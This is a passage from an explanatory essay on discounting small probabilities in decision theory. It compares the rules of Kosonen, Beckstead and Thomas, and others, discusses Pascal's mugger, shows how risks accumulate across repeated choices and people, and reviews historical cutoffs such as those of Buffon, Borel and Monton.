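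Without any cutoff, A is worth $20, C $10.99 and B $10. The comparison with C puts A last because C splits A's 0.02 chance of winning into two chances of 0.01. Doris had the same problem with her two buildings, but here the alternative on offer causes the split.

**Set-dependent state discounting** groups the states once, based on all the available options together. With A, B and C all available, the numbers 1 and 2 form separate states. The agent ignores both and ranks B first, C second and A last, so there is no cycle within this choice. But if only A and B are available, it chooses A, so adding C changes its choice to B even though it doesn't choose C.

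Both versions also violate stochastic dominance. Kosonen keeps the chances and prizes of X and Y but makes them depend on two separate coins. The first coin pays $10 for heads (probability 0.5) and $100 if it lands on its edge (0.01). The second pays $10 for heads (0.49) and $100 for its edge (0.02). With a cutoff of 0.03, the agent ignores every state in which either coin lands on its edge. The first coin is then worth about $5.05 and the second $5, so the agent prefers the first. Yet the second coin is just as likely to pay at least $10 and twice as likely to pay $100. State discounting ranked X and Y correctly when they depended on the same event. The agent's preference has changed, although the chances and prizes are the same, because the prizes now depend on different events.

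**Baseline state discounting** compares each option with a fixed baseline, such as doing nothing. Each option's value doesn't depend on the other options, so the agent's preferences can't form cycles. But the agent can again ignore different events for different options. If the baseline is receiving nothing, X is worth $5.05 and Y is worth $5, as under lexical discounting, so the agent again prefers X, even though X is never better than Y and sometimes worse.

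### Ranking the outcomes before cutting

The remaining rules put the outcomes in order of value and apply the cutoff to the chance of doing at least that well or that badly. In Kosonen's stochastic discounting, the agent values gains of x₁, x₂ and so on, from smallest to largest, in steps:

value = P(at least x₁) × x₁ + P(at least x₂) × (x₂ − x₁) + …

The agent stops adding gains when the chance of getting at least the next amount falls below the cutoff, which in effect caps the largest gains at the last amount it counts. It treats losses the same way, adds them in, and uses full expected utility to break ties.

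X and Y each have a 0.51 chance of paying at least $10, and in both the chance of getting $100 is below the cutoff of 0.03. So each gamble is worth $5.10, and the tie-break correctly favours Y.

Ranking also stops Doris's trick. Her chance of killing at least 99 people is 0.004, above her cutoff of 0.003, so she ignores only the two extra deaths in the fuller building. If each death is a finite loss, she counts 0.396 expected deaths instead of 0.4. If killing civilians is infinitely bad, neither she nor Boris may test. With 301 buildings, the commander ignores only the difference between the fullest building and the second fullest. Similar outcomes are next to each other in the ranking, and splitting one of them doesn't change the total probability of everything at least as bad.

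The forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* proposes grouping neighbouring outcomes to get the same result, but an agent could draw the boundaries between groups in many places. Ranking the outcomes requires no boundaries, because the agent only has to know which outcomes are better than which others and how much probability lies beyond each one.

Stochastic discounting does need a zero point, since it treats gains and losses separately. Suppose the cutoff is 0.02, and someone with $2,000 can take a dollar for certain or accept a gamble with a 0.01 chance of losing $1,000 and a 0.99 chance of gaining $10. If they count changes from their present wealth, they ignore the loss, value the gamble at $9.90 and accept it. If they count total wealth, even the bad result leaves them with $1,000, so they don't ignore it. The gamble is then worth $1,999.90, less than the $2,001 they would have with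 the sure dollar, so they take the dollar. Kosonen thinks counting changes fits the purpose of a cutoff better, because counting totals can let a tiny chance of a huge loss decide the choice.

Under tail discounting, which Beckstead and Thomas proposed, the agent orders all the outcomes from worst to best, removes a slice of probability equal to the cutoff from each end, and rescales the rest so that it sums to 1. If an outcome lies across the edge of a slice, the agent removes only the part inside. It uses the removed slices only to break ties. This method doesn't need a zero point. With the cutoff at 0.03, X and Y each keep a 0.48 chance of $10 out of the remaining 0.94, so both are worth about $5.11 and the tie-break again favours Y.

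This rule gives sensible answers for all three commanders. A slice of 0.003 removes most of Boris's chance of a malfunction but leaves 0.001. It removes Doris's chance of killing 101 people and half her chance of killing 99, which also leaves 0.001. Since killing civilians is infinitely bad, neither may test. Morris's entire chance of a malfunction falls within the slice, so he may test with or without the prizes.

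Pruss's own repair is similar, but it replaces the extreme results with less extreme ones instead of removing them. Half the cutoff applies to each end of the lottery, so the player treats the five highest results as $993 and the five lowest as $4. The average is still $498.50, so the player plays.

Beckstead and Thomas also connect tail discounting with risk-weighted expected utility theory, which lets an agent give extra weight to a gamble's worse or better outcomes according to their rank. Tail discounting is an extreme form of that theory that gives almost no weight to the outcomes at either end. Its defenders can therefore use some of the existing arguments for weighting by rank, although Beckstead and Thomas still think the result is too extreme.

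Kosonen finds a different fault in both ranking rules. Suppose an agent can either get nothing for certain or take an even chance of gaining $1 or losing $1,000,000. It sensibly chooses the safe option. Now suppose that its choice matters only with probability 0.02, and that it otherwise gets $1 whatever it chose. The gamble now has a 0.01 chance of losing $1,000,000. Under stochastic discounting with a cutoff of 0.02, the agent ignores that loss and values the gamble at $0.99 and the safe option at $0.98. It therefore takes the gamble, and would do so even if the loss were a billion times larger. Tail discounting gives the same preference with a cutoff of 0.01.

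This violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which requires that if an agent prefers one option to another, it still prefers that option when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. An agent that violates the axiom is vulnerable to a money pump. Ranking prevents anyone from hiding a harm by splitting it into similar harms, but they can still hide it by diluting it with an unrelated chance of something else.

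### The six risks under each rule

We return to the choice between leaving the six risks of 1/10^100 alone and removing them all with one measure, at a loss of 1.5 units. As before, each harm is a loss of about 10^100 units and the cutoff is 1.5/10^100. We also assume that the risks are mutually exclusive and that nothing worse could happen.

| Rule | Six equally bad harms | Six slightly different harms |
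|---|---|---|
| Naive and lexical | take the measure | leave the risks |
| Pairwise and baseline state | take the measure | leave the risks |
| Set-dependent state | depends on the other options | leave the risks |
| Stochastic | take the measure | take the measure |
| Tail | take the measure | take the measure |

Naive discounting does better than the per-item cutoff in the commenter's puzzle if the harms are exactly equal. The agent then treats them as one outcome with a probability of 6/10^100, which is above the cutoff. But if the harms differ by even one unit, the agent treats them as six outcomes, each with a probability of 1/10^100, and ignores them all. Lexical discounting makes no difference here because it only breaks ties, and the cost of the measure prevents a tie. If the measure were free, the agent would take it.

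State discounting is similarly sensitive to small differences between the harms. Under the set-dependent version, the result also depends on the other options. With only two options, the agent groups six equal harms into one state and takes the measure that removes all six risks. If someone adds six cheaper measures that each remove one risk, every risk becomes a separate state. The agent then ignores them all and no longer takes the measure that removes all six.

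Stochastic discounting gives the six risks almost their full weight. The chance of a harm at least as bad as the mildest is 6/10^100, and this chance falls by 1/10^100 with each step up the ranking. It falls below the cutoff only at the worst harm, so the agent ignores just the amount by which that harm exceeds the second worst.

Tail discounting removes 1.5/10^100 of probability from the bad end and leaves 4.5/10^100. The remaining expected loss is about 4.5 units, so the agent gives up 1.5 units for the measure. For the single risk of 2/10^100, only 0.5/10^100 remains, and the agent won't give up 1.5 units to avoid an expected loss of 0.5 units. The agent therefore acts on the six risks but not on the single one, which is the opposite of the pattern the commenter complained about.

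These results change if something worse could happen. Tail discounting removes the worst outcomes first, so a probable enough risk of something worse fills the whole slice that is removed. According to a forum *Summary* of Kosonen's argument about the far future, tail discounting doesn't ignore human extinction because better and worse outcomes are both likely enough. At a cutoff of 1.5/10^100, almost any harm has a worse and more probable alternative. The agent would then count all six risks in full, as well as a lone risk of 1/10^100. Tail discounting is meant to ignore such risks, but it would do so only when they were close to the worst thing that could happen.

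The same feature weakens the protection against the mugger. An agent that already has a reasonable chance of a future as good as the one the mugger offers doesn't treat that future as extreme, so it may pay. Kosonen describes a baseline version that applies the slices to the difference an option makes, not to the final outcome. On that version, a lone risk of 1/10^100 is negligible whatever else might happen, and the measure that removes all six is still worth taking. But one drawback of ignoring the background is that, as Kosonen notes, the baseline form of stochastic discounting must sometimes violate stochastic dominance.

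If the six harms always occur together, these rules do little better than the simple joint cutoff. Every rule in the table ignores the harms unless worse possibilities keep them out of the tail.

### Cibinel's dilemma

Anyone who discounts small probabilities needs a precise procedure for deciding which ones to ignore. Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that any such procedure, including tail discounting, either leads to verdicts like the fanatical ones it was supposed to prevent or produces cyclic preferences.

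Tail discounting can give full weight to a tiny change in probability, as some of the cutoffs above did with a donation that barely lowers the risk of extinction. If an enormously good future already has an even chance, neither that future nor its absence is in the tails, so the agent will give up a sure gain to raise its chance by 1/10^100. Lowering the cutoff doesn't help, because the good future is then even further from the tails.

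To refuse this trade, the agent has to ignore small differences in probability as well as small probabilities. Pairwise state discounting ignores both, because it separates out the improbable state in which the agent's choice matters. But it also led from A to B to C and back to A.

According to Cibinel, letting the cutoff vary with the context doesn't avoid the dilemma. In the example with A, B and C, an agent could escape the cycle by lowering its cutoff to 0.01. It would then ignore nothing and rank the options by expected value, with A first, C second and B last. But similar cycles can arise at any scale, and an agent that lowers its cutoff whenever one appears will end up counting the tiny chances it wanted to ignore. Cibinel concludes that, without a general framework to support discounting, we have to either accept fanaticism or doubt whether a normative theory of decision is possible.

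The best available reply is to deny that the agent has to rank every pair of options, which *Against Anti-Fanaticism* recommends for its own circle of preferences. A simple version has the agent prefer one option to another only when full expected utility and pairwise state discounting agree. Both methods favour A over B, but they disagree about B and C, and about C and A, so the agent has no preference in either case. The remaining preferences cannot form a cycle, because they all agree with the expected utility ranking, which has no cycles. The agent is also permitted to refuse the mugger, since discounting favours refusing even when expected utility favours paying.

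This reply makes the individuation problem less serious but doesn't remove it. If the six harms differ slightly, the two methods disagree, and the agent may either take the measure or leave the risks, so it isn't required to ignore them. Tarsney's threshold based on stochastic dominance avoids the problem because it applies to sets of outcomes rather than single ones.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B but has no preference between A and C, or between C and B. If it starts with A, it may swap A for C and then C for B. Each swap is permissible because the agent has no preference between the two options, but it ends up with B instead of A, which it prefers. To prevent this, the agent has to take account of its earlier choices, which a rule applied to each decision separately doesn't require.

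## Adding up risks across decisions, people and time

A joint cutoff adds up only the risks that an agent considers together. Suppose the agent meets the six risks of 1/10^100 on six different days and can remove only that day's risk. Each day, it faces a single risk below the cutoff. Stochastic discounting worked well when one measure could remove all six risks, but an agent that applies it one day at a time removes none of them.

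### Minutes and miles

Take again the existential risk of 1 in 100 per century, or about 1 in 5.2 billion per minute. Humanity has to survive each minute to face the next one, so a constant risk of r per minute has to satisfy

(1 − r)^52,600,000 = 0.99

which makes r about 1 in 5.23 billion.

Suppose a guard can remove the risk for the coming minute with a small effort, but ignores any risk below a cutoff of 1 in a billion. The guard ignores the risk this minute and has the same reason to ignore it the next. After a century of such decisions, humanity has run the full 1 percent risk. Lowering the cutoff to 1 in 10 billion helps only if the guard keeps deciding by the minute. The risk per second is 1 in 314 billion, so a guard who decides every second would still ignore it.

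But slicing time more finely cannot get around every cutoff. A risk of 1 percent per century shrinks to the commenter's cutoff of 1/10^100 only over an interval of about 3 × 10^-89 seconds. That is far shorter than the Planck time, about 5 × 10^-44 seconds, below which current physics gives no clear meaning to an interval. The risk per decision therefore stays far above this cutoff however often the agent decides. Slicing by time is mainly a problem for cutoffs that are high enough to be useful in daily life.

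Risk also adds up over distance. *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1978) reports 3.31 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in the United States in 1976. That is about 1 death in 30 million miles, so a 500-mile drive carried a risk of about 1 in 60,000. A driver who ignored risks below 1 in a million would count the risk of the whole drive but ignore the risk of each of its 500 one-mile stretches.

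This driver can easily avoid the problem, because fastening the belt once covers all 500 miles. An agent that weighs a precaution against all the risk it would reduce adds up the risk from every mile. The same answer works for the century if one measure would protect humanity throughout. It fails when the agent has to repeat the precaution, as the guard does every minute and a driver does on every new trip.

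### Risk per trip and risk per lifetime

Slovic and his colleagues asked why so few motorists wore seat belts when most knew that belts work. They estimated that 1 trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury. An expected-utility maximiser could still find a belt worthwhile. If it values its life at $10 million and a belt halves the risk of death, wearing one is worth about $1.40 a trip, even without counting injuries. But people have limited attention, and each safe trip without a belt reinforces the habit of not wearing one.

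The average American made about 800 car trips a year, or 40,000 in fifty years. If the risks on different trips are independent and the chance of a fatal accident is 1 in 3,500,000 per trip, the lifetime chance of a fatal accident is 1 − (1 − 1/3,500,000)^40,000, or about 1 percent. The lifetime chance of at least one disabling injury is about 33 percent.

To see whether the longer view would change people's minds, the researchers recruited 79 people, mostly students, through a newspaper at the University of Oregon. They randomly gave each person the figures for either one trip or 40,000 trips.

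| | One trip | 40,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of death | 1 in 3.5 million | about 1 in 100 |
| Chance of disabling injury | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 3 |
| Expected the information to change their belt use | 4 of 41 people (10%) | 39%, all towards more use |
| Favoured a law requiring belts or air bags | 54% | 78% |

The difference is large, but the numbers may not have caused all of it, because the researchers also told the first group that belts were unnecessary and the second that they were important. When everyone later saw both sets of figures with the accompanying arguments, 80 percent found the case based on 40,000 trips more convincing. The study measured what people expected to do, and Slovic and colleagues warned that the change in attitude might not last or affect behaviour. In a later study of flood risk, Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006) found that people told the chance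 of a flood over 30 years perceived more danger than people told the chance for one year. This supports the idea that a longer period makes a risk seem more dangerous, but not that it changes what people do.

An earlier experiment by Slovic's group suggests that people use something like a cutoff. Players in a farm management game could insure against hazards with the same expected loss but different probabilities. 73 percent of players bought insurance against a loss with a 25 percent chance, but only 33 percent did when the chance was 0.2 percent, even though they would have lost the farm if it happened. In other laboratory experiments, the group persuaded people to insure against rare threats by having them consider a longer period.

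Whether the trip or the lifetime is the right unit remains an open question. Slovic and colleagues thought that motorists and safety officials could each defend their view "with some justice". The motorist sees a negligible risk on today's trip, while the official sees 163 billion trips a year, about 47,000 of which end in a fatal accident at the estimated rate. The official also knows that any increase in seat belt use will save lives.

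### Two permissible acts and an impermissible pair

The same problem arises in ethics for absolutist theories, which forbid certain acts however much good they would do. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, imagine a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can save them only by shooting the skier. Your theory allows you to kill a would-be murderer in defence of others but never an innocent person, and you don't know whether the skier means harm. One solution is to set a cutoff, so that you may shoot if the chance that the skier is innocent is below, say, 10 percent.

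Suppose two skiers on separate slopes each threaten a different group of ten people, and each skier has an independent 8 percent chance of being innocent. The rule lets you shoot either one. But if you shoot both, the chance that you kill at least one innocent person is 1 − 0.92², or about 15 percent, which the rule seems to forbid. Unlike small-probability discounting, the rule doesn't have to treat the 8 percent risk as zero, since that risk can still count against a shot that would do little good. But it has the same problem when risks are added together.

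Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, calls the principle at stake "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong": if it is appropriate to do A whether or not you do B, and to do B whether or not you do A, then it is appropriate to do both. The phrase "whether or not" excludes cases such as a bomb with two wires, where cutting either wire alone defuses the bomb but cutting both sets it off. The principle still applies to the skiers, because shooting one doesn't affect what happens when you shoot the other.

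A cutoff can also make an agent reject two acts that it ought to perform together. Huemer considers the view that a great work of art is worth more than any amount of lesser benefit. Two struggling artists each need $10,000, and each has a chance just below the cutoff of producing a masterpiece. A donor with $20,000 who considers the artists separately gives everything to poverty relief. If the donor considers them together, the chance of a masterpiece is above the cutoff, so both artists get the money.

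Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty: a reply to Jackson and Smith*, argue that the paradox disappears if the moral rule rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to an 8 percent chance of being an innocent victim. Neither faces a 15 percent chance, so neither has a stronger complaint when you shoot both.

Their reply suggests adding up the risks that fall on the same person, so a driver's 40,000 trips would be counted together. But Huemer points out that this approach gives terrible results when a harm could fall on any of a large number of people. In his example, Joe is a soldier in a just war who can end the war and save many lives by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 percent chance of being an innocent non-combatant. Joe could also end the war by having a computer choose one of ten cities at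 random and destroying it with a nuclear missile, which would kill a million innocent people. If the cutoff is 10 percent for each person, Joe may not shoot the brother but may destroy the city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities has only a 10 percent chance of being killed.

Another reply is to judge whole sequences of acts. On this view, you may shoot the second skier if you haven't shot the first, but not if you have. Huemer thinks this looks reasonable for two acts but absurd for a court system. Suppose the courts may not run more than a 10 percent risk of punishing an innocent person, and they convict only when the chance of innocence is below 1 in 10,000. If the chance were close to 1 in 10,000 in every case, the total risk would pass 10 percent after about 1,050 convictions, and the courts would have to stop. If each jury counts only its own past decisions, the standard of proof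 depends on who is on the jury. With a limit of 5 percent, a new jury could convict at 95 percent certainty, but a jury that had already convicted someone with a 4 percent chance of innocence would need about 99 percent.

A defender of the cutoff can instead apply it only to single choices, not to pairs, so that if each shot is permissible, both are. Absolutist rules often work this way. If you must not lie, for instance, you must not tell one lie now to avoid telling five later. But then whether you may fire a single bullet that could kill both skiers depends on whether you could also have shot them separately. If you could have, firing it carries out two permissible choices, so you may. If you could only hit both or neither, firing it is one choice with a 15 percent risk, so you may not. Applied to tiny risks, this reply also allows the guard to ignore every minute of the century.

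Martin Smith blames this problem on using probability to measure risk. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, imagines someone who spends an hour in a quarantine facility without protection and has a 0.8 chance of infection. If we divide the hour into 3,600 seconds, the average risk per second is about 1 in 4,500. A visitor who ignores the risk in every second has ignored the possibility of infection altogether. Smith suggests a cutoff based on what he calls normic risk, which depends on how abnormal an event would be, and so on how much explanation it would need. An infection in a quarantine facility needs no special explanation whichever second it occurs in, so dividing the hour doesn't make the risk ignorable.

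Normic risk prevents splitting, but it also prevents risks from adding up. In Smith's formal account, "A or B" is as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two. Suppose a fatal crash on a short drive, with a sober driver and a sound car, is abnormal enough to ignore. Then a fatal crash on at least one of a billion such drives is no less abnormal, so a transport minister with a normic cutoff could ignore it even though it is almost certain. Smith accepts that a probable outcome can count as ignorable and finds this troubling. He suggests a stricter cutoff when the stakes are high, and adds that an agent may ignore such a risk but doesn't have to.

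Huemer would give up absolute rules. If killing an innocent person for certain has a finite moral weight W, a chance p of doing so has weight p × W. The weights for the two skiers then add up to the same total whether you consider them separately or together. This is how expected utility adds up risks, so it solves the two-skier problem but doesn't stop a mugger who can make W as large as they like.

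### Judging similar choices together

Regulators can face the same difficulty. The precautionary principle tells governments to guard against serious harm even when the science is uncertain. Stefánsson argues in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* that the principle may imply that we should allow each chemical in a set but not the whole set, even if the chemicals don't interact. For example, a regulator that accepts up to a 1 in a million chance of catastrophe could approve 20 chemicals with independent risks of 1 in 10 million each, creating a combined risk of about 1 in 500,000. Stefánsson concludes that a risk manager can't apply the principle safely without remembering every past decision and foreseeing every future one. He adds that many other decision rules have similar problems when trivial harms add up.

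Yoaav Isaacs replied to Nicholas Smith in *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016). He used repeated choices to argue that no probability should be ignored, because an agent who ignores small probabilities must either violate dominance or accept arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily small rewards.

Suppose pressing a button pays one cent and carries a 1 in 2 million chance of death. An agent that ignores risks below 1 in a million treats this as a free cent. It has the same reason to press again, so it keeps pressing, once a second. Ten million presses would take 116 days and earn $100,000, but the agent has a more than 99 percent chance of dying before it finishes. It would do the same for a thousandth of a cent per press.

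Nicholas Smith and Monton reply that the agent should judge similar choices together. If it expects 10 million chances to press the button, it should decide whether to accept the whole series, which carries a risk of death far above the cutoff. This is a sensible way to think about the button, and the lifetime figures in the seat-belt experiment encouraged people to think about driving the same way. But the agent then needs a way to decide which choices belong together.

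Suppose the agent finds a different device each time, such as a lever, a dial or a pedal, always with the same risk and reward. If only choices involving the same device count as similar, the agent will use every device and probably die. Grouping choices by the harm they risk therefore makes more sense. But then a driver's trips belong with showers, stairs, medicines and everything else that might kill the driver, and the group includes most of what the driver does.

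The agent also has to decide how far ahead to look. Suppose a driver has a cutoff of 1 in a million and adds up the risk of death on all their remaining trips. Assume for simplicity that each trip carries a risk of 1 in 3.5 million, which wearing a seat belt removes entirely. With four trips left, the total is just above the cutoff. With three left, it is below, so the driver stops wearing a belt, even though the belt would reduce the risk on each remaining trip by as much as it did on the earlier ones.

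The problem can then spread backwards. With four trips left, the driver can foresee that they won't wear a belt on the last three. Wearing one now would remove the risk on only one trip, which is below the cutoff. If the driver counts only the protection their present choice brings about, they leave the belt off. They can foresee this with five trips left, so they leave it off then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier trip. The driver can avoid this by adopting a policy of always wearing a belt and sticking to it. But they then have to wear it even on trips when the risk they can still remove is below their cutoff.

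Past choices count toward the total only if they still carry risk. A driver can leave out a trip that has ended safely. A chemical can remain dangerous for as long as people use it, so the regulator has to keep counting its risk after approving it.

### Whose choices count

Small chances can also add up when each person makes only one choice. Suppose a boat is missing in an area covered by a satellite photograph. A million volunteers each receive a different square of the photograph, and each square takes ten minutes to check. Each volunteer has a 1 in a million chance of finding the boat. If they all ignore chances below 1 in 100,000, nobody looks, although they would be certain to find the boat if they all did.

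Kosonen connects small-probability discounting to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called each-we dilemmas, in which each person can succeed by a certain standard while the group does worse by the same standard. Suppose volunteers are deciding whether to search for a missing boat. Under individual difference-making, each considers whether their own search has a large enough chance of finding it, and they may all decide not to look. Under collective difference-making, they consider whether all their searches together have a large enough chance, and they all look. The distinction also matters for preventing human extinction, because one donation may have a negligible chance of making the difference while the combined chance for all donations is well above the cutoff.

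Collective difference-making gives the right result for the boat, but it is hard to say why other people's choices should matter so much. A volunteer has a 1 in a million chance of finding the boat whether or not anyone else looks. Five volunteers would have a combined chance of 1 in 200,000, and each could ignore it. Twenty would have a combined chance of 1 in 50,000, and each would have to look, even though each person's own chance of finding the boat would still be 1 in a million. An expected-utility maximiser would look if a one-in-a-million chance of a rescue was worth ten minutes, however many volunteers there were.

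In other cases, whether a person's contribution helps depends on what others do. If a flood barrier needs a thousand workers and only three will come, the fact that a thousand people could build it doesn't give a fourth person a good reason to turn up. The group should include only people who are likely to help. But if everyone applies that test, they may all stay at home because they expect everyone else to.

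Pooling choices across people also raises Huemer's problem with the courts again. If all juries share one limit on risk, each conviction uses up part of it, so a defendant could go free because of the evidence in a stranger's trial.

### When nothing may be ignored

An agent could avoid these questions by putting every risk into one group. Slovic and colleagues mention falling elevators, bursting dams and exploding televisions as dangers that people routinely ignore. Each is very unlikely to harm a particular person today. But there are so many dangers, and so many people, that at least one of the dangers will almost certainly harm someone. If the agent compares this combined risk with its cutoff, it can't ignore any of the risks.

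Slovic and colleagues argue that people would be too preoccupied with risk to live productively if they didn't ignore many hazards. An agent without such limits on its attention could count every risk and still decline most precautions because their burdens outweigh their benefits. But it would then be maximising expected utility without a cutoff, so it would lose the cutoff's protection from the mugger.

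Even a small group of threats can remove that protection. Suppose two strangers make separate threats, each with an independent 1/10^100 chance of being true. Each chance is below a cutoff of 1.5/10^100, but the chance that at least one threat is true is almost 2/10^100. An agent that groups the threats has to count both, and if the threatened harms are large enough, it pays both strangers. One stranger repeating the same threat doesn't have this effect, because the repetitions are all true or all false, so their probabilities don't add up. Reaching a cutoff of 1 in a million would take about 10^94 independent threats.

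An agent can limit how much risk it ignores overall without grouping its decisions. Suppose it makes at most N decisions and, in each one, ignores possibilities with a combined probability of less than t. The chance that anything it ignored ever happens is less than N × t, whether or not the risks are linked. If 8 billion people each made one decision a second for a century, they would make about 2.5 × 10^19 decisions. With a cutoff of 1.5/10^100 in each, the chance that anything they ignored would happen is less than 4/10^81. With a cutoff of 1 in a million for the same number of decisions, N × t is far greater than 1, so the formula gives no useful limit.

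This limits the probability of the ignored harms but not their size, so the expected loss can still be enormous if the harms are large enough.

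## Choosing the number and its unit

Published proposals for the cutoff range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10^50. The oldest ones are based on risks that sensible people already ignore.

### Proposed cutoffs

The Comte de Buffon set his cutoff at 1 in 10,000 because his mortality tables gave a 56-year-old man about that chance of dying on any given day, and he thought such a man has no fear of it. *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'* (Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca, 2010) explains that this was his standard for "moral certainty", which is good enough for practical conclusions. For physical certainty, a much stricter standard that he applied to events such as the sunrise, he put the odds at one to 2^2,189,999, or roughly 1 in 10^659,000. The exponent of 2 is one less than the number of days in 6,000 years. The commenter's 1/10^100 is therefore negligible by Buffon's first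 standard but far too large to be negligible by his second.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, chose 1 in 144,768. According to Kosonen, he chose it because it was the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within 24 hours and a 37-year-old's, and he thought this difference would worry nobody. Unlike Buffon's figure, which is a whole risk, Condorcet's is the difference between two risks, either of which could be larger than the difference itself.

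In the twentieth century Émile Borel, another French mathematician, proposed cutoffs of 10^-6 on the human scale, 10^-15 on the terrestrial scale and 10^-50 on the cosmic scale (Shafer 2006, *From Cournot's Principle to Market Efficiency*). According to TalkOrigins, a website about the dispute over evolution, Borel took the first from a traffic death rate of one per million in Paris, which Parisians ignored, and got the second by dividing the first by a world population of roughly a billion. If a billion people each run a risk of 10^-15, the chance that the event happens to any of them is about one in a million.

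Borel and some of the others were mainly asking when a probability is small enough for us to predict that the event won't happen. Shafer calls the general idea Cournot's principle, after the economist and mathematician Augustin Cournot. Under this principle, an event of very small probability won't happen if someone has singled it out in advance. That condition is needed because anyone who flips a coin 332 times produces a sequence that had a probability of about 1/10^100, but nobody would have named that sequence beforehand. The principle is about what to expect, so we need a further argument to show that we may ignore an enormous loss because we don't expect it.

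Monton's cutoff does concern decisions. He would pay $50 to play the St. Petersburg game, even if every dollar were worth the same to him. Each prize that the cutoff doesn't exclude adds one dollar to the game's expected value, so fifty prizes must remain. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* points out that this puts his cutoff between 1/2^51 and 1/2^50, or about 1 in 10^15.

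| Proposal | Cutoff | Basis | Exclusive risks of 1/10^100 needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1/10,000 | daily risk of death at 56 | 10^96 |
| Condorcet | 1/144,768 | difference in daily risk between 47 and 37 | 7 × 10^94 |
| Borel, human scale | 10^-6 | traffic deaths in Paris | 10^94 |
| Borel, terrestrial scale | 10^-15 | the same, divided by world population | 10^85 |
| Monton | about 10^-15 | a $50 price for the St. Petersburg game | 9 × 10^84 |
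| Borel, cosmic scale | 10^-50 | doubts about physical laws | 10^50 |

The commenter's risk of 1/10^100 is about 85 orders of magnitude below Monton's cutoff. The observable universe contains around 10^80 atoms, so it would take about 90,000 such risks per atom to reach that cutoff. An agent with any cutoff in the table would ignore the single risk of 2/10^100, the six risks of 1/10^100, and all seven together.

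This removes the inconsistency from the commenter's example, but the rule is still inconsistent. An agent that applies Monton's cutoff to each risk separately acts on one risk of 1/10^15 but ignores six mutually exclusive risks of 0.4/10^15 each, which together are more than twice as probable.

### Why not ten times higher?

To set a cutoff, Buffon and Condorcet each looked in daily mortality for a risk, or a difference in risk, that nobody worries about, and their answers differ by a factor of 14. *On the value of annuities and reversionary payments, with numerous tables*, an old actuarial treatise, mentions both and calls the fraction arbitrary. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Hey and colleagues quote, didn't object to treating extremely improbable events as impossible, but he thought there would usually be no good theoretical reason to choose 10^-5 over 10^-10.

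**Personal choice.** Monton agrees that no single number is right for everyone and calls the cutoff "subjective within reason". The treatise on annuities similarly suggests that it might be useful for each man to work out which risks his own temperament lets him disregard. If that is correct, Monton only has to report his own cutoff and doesn't have to show that one ten times higher would be a mistake.

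But it is hard to infer a precise cutoff from someone's preferences. Each extra dollar they would pay for the St. Petersburg game halves the cutoff, so someone who would pay $47 instead of $50 has a cutoff eight times higher. Few people can value the game that exactly. The inferred cutoff can also change with the size of the prizes. If the prizes were a thousand times larger, a player with Monton's cutoff should pay $50,000. A player who would pay at most $50 for the ordinary game and $20,000 for the larger one has a cutoff of about 1 in 10^15 judging by the first price and 1 in a million judging by the second.

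Smith treats the cutoff as an input that decision theory doesn't have to supply, and suggests that our judgments about particular choices can help locate it. He then gives two judgments that no probability cutoff fits. Most of us would drive to a pharmacy to relieve a friend's headache, although the drive carries a tiny risk of killing somebody. But we wouldn't get the painkillers by entering an innocent person in a lottery where one ticket means death, however many blank tickets there were. With enough blank tickets, the lottery is less likely to kill somebody than the drive, so any cutoff that lets us ignore the risk of the drive also lets us ignore the risk of the lottery.

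The personal view is also weakest when one party sets the number for others. A person may decide how much risk to ignore in their own life, but a regulator or the designer of an AI system has to justify the number with a reason that the people exposed to the risk could accept, not with their own temperament.

**What an agent will meet in a lifetime.** Sotala looks for a more principled number in *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a post on LessWrong. The starting point is the long-run argument for expected value, which fails when an agent can't repeat a gamble often enough. Suppose a stranger's promise has a 1 in 10^21 chance of being true. Someone who accepted one such offer every second for sixty years would accept 1.9 billion of them, and the chance that none ever paid off would be 0.999999999998. Sotala therefore proposes ignoring a probability p if

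L × p < R

where L is the number of such deals the agent could make in its lifetime and R is the smallest expected number of successes that it cares about. With one deal a second and R = 1, the cutoff is about 1 in 1.9 billion.

This explains why the cutoff should be near one number and not another a trillion times smaller, which is more than Buffon's method does. But it doesn't fix the cutoff to within a few factors of ten, because that depends on R. Sotala admits to having no objective way to set R, and says that R = 1 is probably too high because it would mean not wearing seat belts. The figures from the seat-belt experiment confirm this, since a driver can expect about 0.011 fatal accidents over 40,000 trips, and R has to be lower than that before the risk counts. Choosing between 0.01 and 0.001 for R raises the same problem as choosing the original cutoff.

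L isn't fixed either. Sotala notes that it could cover one person's life or the life of the species. If it covers 8 billion people who each make one decision a second for a century, the cutoff falls to about 1 in 2.5 × 10^19. One commenter on the post suggests setting L to the usable lifespan of the universe.

Another commenter argues that the number isn't arbitrary, because some cutoff gives the agent the best median outcome, the one that half of its possible lives would exceed. But maximizing the median can rule out sensible precautions. About 99 percent of drivers never have a fatal accident and about two thirds never have a disabling one, so the median driver gains nothing from a seat belt. An agent that considered the belt by itself would therefore not wear it if it were even slightly uncomfortable.

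**The resolution of the evidence.** A post by the research organisation Rethink Priorities distinguishes small chances that we know from small probabilities that express our ignorance, and defends ignoring the second kind. We know the chance that a fair coin lands tails fifty times in a row, but not the chance that a mugger is telling the truth, where "1 in a billion" may only mean "very low".

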